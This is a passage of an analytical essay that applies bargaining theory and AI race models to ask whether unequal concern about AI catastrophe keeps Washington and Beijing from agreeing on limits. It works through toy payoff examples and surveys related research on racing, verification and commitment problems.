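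The deal disappears when B also overestimates its chance of winning, so that each government thinks it is the favourite. Overconfidence alone would not have prevented a deal. If B expected to win with a chance of 0.6 but also saw a 20 percent risk, it would need only 0.38, and the two minimums would add up to 0.76. If B saw even a 5 percent risk, its minimum would fall to 0.62, just low enough for a deal.

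In the last row, the governments agree about the risk and still reach no deal. If racing is safe, they are right to refuse, because by complying they would lose 20 in total and gain no protection. If racing is dangerous, they miss a deal because both underestimate the danger. Bringing the two leaderships' beliefs closer together therefore doesn't help them reach a deal if both end up unworried.

In this example, one government's worry can make up for the other's lack of it. A deal becomes possible if both put the risk of catastrophe at about 7 percent, or if A puts it at 12.5 percent or more and B sees none. These thresholds depend heavily on how bad A thinks a catastrophe would be. If A thinks the loss would be ten times the value of the prize, it only has to put the risk at about 2 percent, even if B sees none.

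Equally informed leaders might not be equally worried. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational people with the same information reach the same estimate, so he attributes lasting disagreement between rational governments to secrets. Secrets explain some of the disagreement about AI, because companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't. But researchers who read the same papers also disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Fearon would attribute this to the limits of human reasoning about a complicated world. If Washington and Beijing exchanged evidence, their leaders might still disagree as much as before.

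### Why an indifferent government may be cheaper to persuade

Instead of dividing the prize, one government could pay the other in something else, such as tariff cuts or purchases of farm goods. Suppose A keeps the whole prize and pays B to comply. A has 90 after its compliance cost and expects 28 from racing, so it can pay up to 62. An unworried B expects 40 from racing and has a compliance cost of 10, so it needs at least 50. Any payment between 50 and 62 suits both.

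Suppose B also thinks advanced AI will matter much less, and values the prize at 20. Racing is then worth only 8 to B, and it asks for 18. A can still pay up to 62, so a deal is much easier. If the governments could only divide the prize, B's low valuation would instead prevent a deal. B would need 0.90 of the prize to cover its costs and A would still need 0.38, which together exceed the whole.

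The argument is therefore wrong to treat all inattention as a reason to demand more. A leader who thinks little about AGI probably sees less danger in a race, which leads him to demand more in exchange for an agreement, but he also sees less to win, which leads him to demand less. The government that would demand the most is one that expects AI to be decisive and sees no danger in it. Trump's public remarks are closer to that description than Xi's. If Chinese officials care more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI, limits on the very largest training runs might deprive them of little that they want.

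Fearon thinks payments of this kind should usually be possible, because states can trade money, goods or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. But governments often fail to think of such trades or can't win support for them at home. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon notes that probably nobody thought of letting the two candidates alternate. An American president who exchanged tariff cuts for Chinese limits on AI would have to defend the deal to voters it hurt.

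The form of payment also matters. Tariff cuts don't change the odds of the race, but AI chips do. If A paid in chips and they raised B's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, an unworried B would want 70 instead of 50 to stay in the deal.

#### Hiding the price

B also has no reason to admit that it would accept 18. Fearon's main explanation of war is that leaders have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In a crisis they usually exaggerate their willingness to fight, but in a negotiation over AI safety they could gain by understating their fear, because the less worried government gets the better terms. A leader who calls AI wonderful and harmless may believe it, or may be saying so to get a better deal.

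This can prevent a deal that both would accept. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B's minimum payment is 18 or 50, and can make only one offer. If A offers 50, B accepts and A is left with 40. If A offers 18, it has an even chance of being left with 72 or ending up in a race worth 28, which averages 50. A therefore does better by offering 18, so half the time there is no deal, even though A would rather pay 50 than race. More rounds of bargaining would help, but a B that would accept 18 could pretend to need 50, so talk alone wouldn't show A which minimum B has.

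In this version, the obstacle is that A doesn't know what B believes. Two governments with identical beliefs could fail to reach a bargain for the same reason if neither knew that their beliefs matched.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula describes a government that has already worked out its interests. An inattentive government may not have anyone to do that. If no official has the job of negotiating about catastrophic risk, a generous offer may go to a foreign ministry that can't accept it, or to a trade negotiator with other priorities, such as soybeans. This is the clearest way low salience, as distinct from disbelief, could stop a deal, but it is easier to fix than disbelief. A president or general secretary can appoint a negotiator quickly, and Beijing accepted the American idea of an incident channel within a week in September 2026. Inattention is therefore more likely to delay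 a deal than to prevent one.

A request for limits can also make the other side suspicious. If A asks for them, B may conclude that A secretly expects to lose. In the toy example, that could raise B's estimate of its own chances from 0.4 to 0.6 and its minimum share from 0.50 to 0.70, which would make a deal impossible. B might also conclude that A wants to freeze its lead, as Chinese state media did when an American executive called for a slower pace. Warnings are hard to believe when the person giving them would benefit from being believed. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told Germany that Russia would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. German leaders discounted Russia's warnings because they expected Russia to bluff, and the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

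Proving a capability to a rival can help the rival counter or copy it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia was confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at even. Japan had offered compromises, and Russia might have accepted one if it had known what Japan knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan. A government trying to prove that a new model can break into power grids has a similar difficulty, since the demonstration might teach its rival how to do it.

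#### When beliefs change after the deal

A deal with a country whose leaders pay little attention to AI may not last. Suppose B accepts 18 because it values the prize at 20, and then its leaders come to think that AI is worth 100. If they still see no danger, they would want 50 and be tempted to leave. If they also come to see a 20 percent risk, they would want only 22, so the old terms are nearly good enough. The outcome depends on whether B's leaders learn about AI's power before its dangers.

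Warnings about AGI tend to convey both its danger and its power, because explaining how a system could overpower humanity also means explaining how powerful it would be. A campaign to draw more of Xi's or Trump's attention to AGI might therefore lead to a deal or to a faster race. A government in A's position could protect itself by offering B more than B needs to accept the deal. If A offered 30, B would be content to stay in the deal even if it learned of the danger and the power at once, and A would still be far below its limit of 62.

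The worried side can also change its mind. If A accepts a share of 0.45 and later decides that there was no danger, its minimum rises to 0.70 and it has a reason to quit. A new president can cause such a change overnight, as happened when Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule.

#### When the deal doesn't remove the danger

In the toy example, a deal removes the whole risk, which is a generous assumption. Suppose A expects some cheating and thinks the deal would only halve the danger, from 20 percent to 10. Its minimum share rises from 0.38 to about 0.53. If B shares both beliefs, its minimum is about 0.36, so a deal is still possible. If B sees no danger, its minimum is 0.50, and the two minimums add up to 1.03, so no split satisfies both. Weak verification or unequal belief alone would not have blocked this deal, but together they do.

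Strict verification also raises the compliance cost *c*, because companies would have to admit inspectors, reveal how they use their chips and perhaps risk their secrets. If both governments see a 20 percent risk, the compliance cost can rise from 10 to 30 for each before the deal fails, but only to 16 if A alone sees the risk. Unequal concern therefore does most harm to agreements that are costly to verify, which probably include any limit on training.

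### What models of AI races add

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think it makes little sense to treat an international technology race as bargaining over shares of a pie, because the winner may gain power over its rivals very suddenly. If the prize can't be divided, the only possible deal is for the winner to pay the loser in other goods, and the loser has to trust the winner to keep paying. Models of races show what happens when the governments don't make a deal.

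Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI works without disaster equals its level of safety. Enmity between the teams can vary, and at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

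Take two teams whose abilities can be anything from 0 to 1, so that dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible difference in ability. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

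Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, but teams do it anyway because the team that takes more care is more likely to lose. A race can therefore end in disaster at least half the time even when all the teams have the same accurate beliefs about the danger. Less enmity between teams reduces the risk. In these examples, the risk is also lower when teams can't tell whether they are close to winning, because they then have less reason to take risks.

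Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to this model, so that the better team doesn't always win. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because taking slightly less care raises the chance of winning by more. If the rivals' abilities become public, they may relax if they are far apart or cut corners if they are close. On balance, the race is safer when abilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is very decisive.

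Verifying a limit complicates an agreement because it requires governments to reveal something about their AI. If both leaderships think a small lead will be decisive, revealing that they are nearly level could speed up the race. The danger is smaller if one of them expects to catch up later, as Chinese officials seem to.

Real governments can spend money to improve their chances of winning. The toy example leaves this out. It fixes each side's chance, so a government that thinks it is behind accepts a smaller share. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the missile race of the 1950s, in which the side that thought it was behind built more weapons. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and responded by building more missiles. By 1961, when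 Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

#### How scared states have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), examines when it would be in a state's own interest to pause work on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure the researchers base loosely on expert surveys, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. The researchers measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

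Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. According to the formulas in the paper, a state that rates the harm from losing control below about 1.6 should race whatever its rival does. Above about 8.9, it should pause whatever its rival does. In between, it should pause only if its rival will. More doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers both thresholds, because racing is then less likely to bring victory.

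Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost and leave unequal beliefs to future work, but we can put unequal costs into their formulas. If A judges the cost to be 3 and B judges it to be 1, B races whatever A does, so A races too. A joint pause would be stable if both judged the cost to be 3, so in this case unequal beliefs block restraint, as the argument predicts.

However, B would sign an agreement, because a joint pause is worth 0.50 to it and a joint race only about 0.28. Racing while A pauses is worth about 0.57, so B would then be tempted to cheat. A could remove the temptation with a reward worth slightly more than 0.07 to B that stops if B cheats. A gains about 0.5 from a joint pause, so it would still be much better off after providing the reward, but this works only if A can detect cheating in time. The less worried government is therefore more likely to break a promise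 than to refuse to make one. This gives Washington and Beijing reason to worry about each other's beliefs even after they sign an agreement.

#### When equal worry is still not enough

Writers disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race even if it knows the other will stop, or a trust dilemma, in which each would stop if it were sure the other would. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. They reason that if it would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it would also risk war between great powers and loss of control, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. This argument applies only to governments that take the idea of superintelligence seriously. A government that doesn't has little fear of the race but also little reason to join it. Abraham,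 Kavner and Moon treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Another RAND author, Root (2026), found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies can race, or they can develop AI slowly enough that neither gets ahead of the safety research.

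Pacing together is better for both companies only if the risk of disaster from racing exceeds the extra growth in profits that racing brings. If racing would make profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster, the disaster risk must be equivalent to more than 5 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low and isn't stable when the risk is high. At medium risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and what the companies do depends on what they expect from each other.

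In that middle case, two equally worried leaders could keep racing because each expects the other to. They would need reassurance, which talks can provide, more than new evidence about risk. Secrecy makes reassurance harder. In an extension of the model, companies can hide new systems before releasing them, and the longer they can hide them, the more they gain by breaking the understanding. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for companies that can't monitor each other well. When risk is high, each company wants to stop only if its rivals stop, and the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to give up first.

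In Fudenberg and Koh's version of the slower pace, the leading company slows or stops while the company behind continues at full speed until it catches up. Washington would have to give up its lead, which few American officials would accept. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they model companies that care only about profit. Governments also care about losing citizens in a catastrophe, so they should be willing to slow down at a lower risk than companies would.

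Treaty designers have mostly set unequal belief aside. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that signatories may believe in the risks more or less strongly, then assumes that they treat AI as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of rules built into AI chips, assumes a chance of doom of at least 10 percent, on the grounds that unconcerned states wouldn't be interested in an agreement. These assumptions are reasonable for designing a treaty, but the toy example suggests that an unconcerned state might be interested if it were offered enough in return.

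### Rival explanations

Other explanations of why there is no agreement don't depend on any difference in concern.

#### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Threats to retaliate later don't help, because the victim would be dead. An AI race would be like this if the first country to build superintelligence could disable its rivals for good. If the loser could recover in a year or two, the threat to resume racing would deter most cheating.

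A second kind of unenforceable promise is about future terms. A country gaining power might offer its rival a fair deal today, but it can't guarantee fair terms once it is stronger. Fearon argues that declining states start preventive wars because they fear the peace they would have to accept later. Powell (2006) traces several such problems to large, rapid shifts in power, which many people expect advanced AI to cause. One remedy is for the rising state to give up some of its new strength, for example by sharing access to its best AI systems.

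Low concern can make a bargain easier, because a government that expects AI to improve gradually doesn't fear a sudden shift and so needs fewer guarantees. If its leaders came to believe that AGI was close and decisive, they might worry more about accidents but trust their rival less.

#### Cheating that nobody can see

A government willing to punish cheating may fail to detect it, or detect it too late. According to the study of chip-based rules, an agreement is more stable the less a cheater can improve its chance of winning before it is caught. A company that trains software in secret could gain a large lead in months. Two equally frightened leaders would have this problem too, although fear would make them more willing to pay for inspections.

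#### Quarrels about other things

Linking issues can prevent a deal, as it did when it stopped the nuclear talks of 2024, but it can also make one possible by letting a government offer concessions on another issue. Fearon cites work by James Morrow that attributes many failures to link issues to private information. A government that offers tariff cuts in exchange for AI limits reveals how badly it wants the limits, so it may prefer not to make the offer.

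#### Comparing them

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| One side is less concerned | It ignores proposals, or asks a high price for limits | Payment in goods it values, or better evidence of danger |
| Neither side is very concerned | Nobody proposes limits | An incident or evidence that alarms both |
| Neither can trust the other's promises | Each insists that the other stop first, or wants to catch up before it stops | Small steps, shared access, more equal capabilities |
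| Neither can see cheating | Talks reach the details and fail over inspections | Better monitoring |
| Other disputes interfere | Talks stop and restart with quarrels over trade or Taiwan | A channel that both agree to keep open |

So far the evidence fits a shared lack of urgency better than a large difference in concern, because neither government has publicly proposed a limit for the other to refuse. Disputes over other issues have also interrupted talks. If either government does propose a limit, making promises credible and inspecting compliance could still prove harder than overcoming unequal concern. Payment or a good briefing might persuade an unconcerned leader to negotiate, but neither would show him what is running in the other country's data centres.
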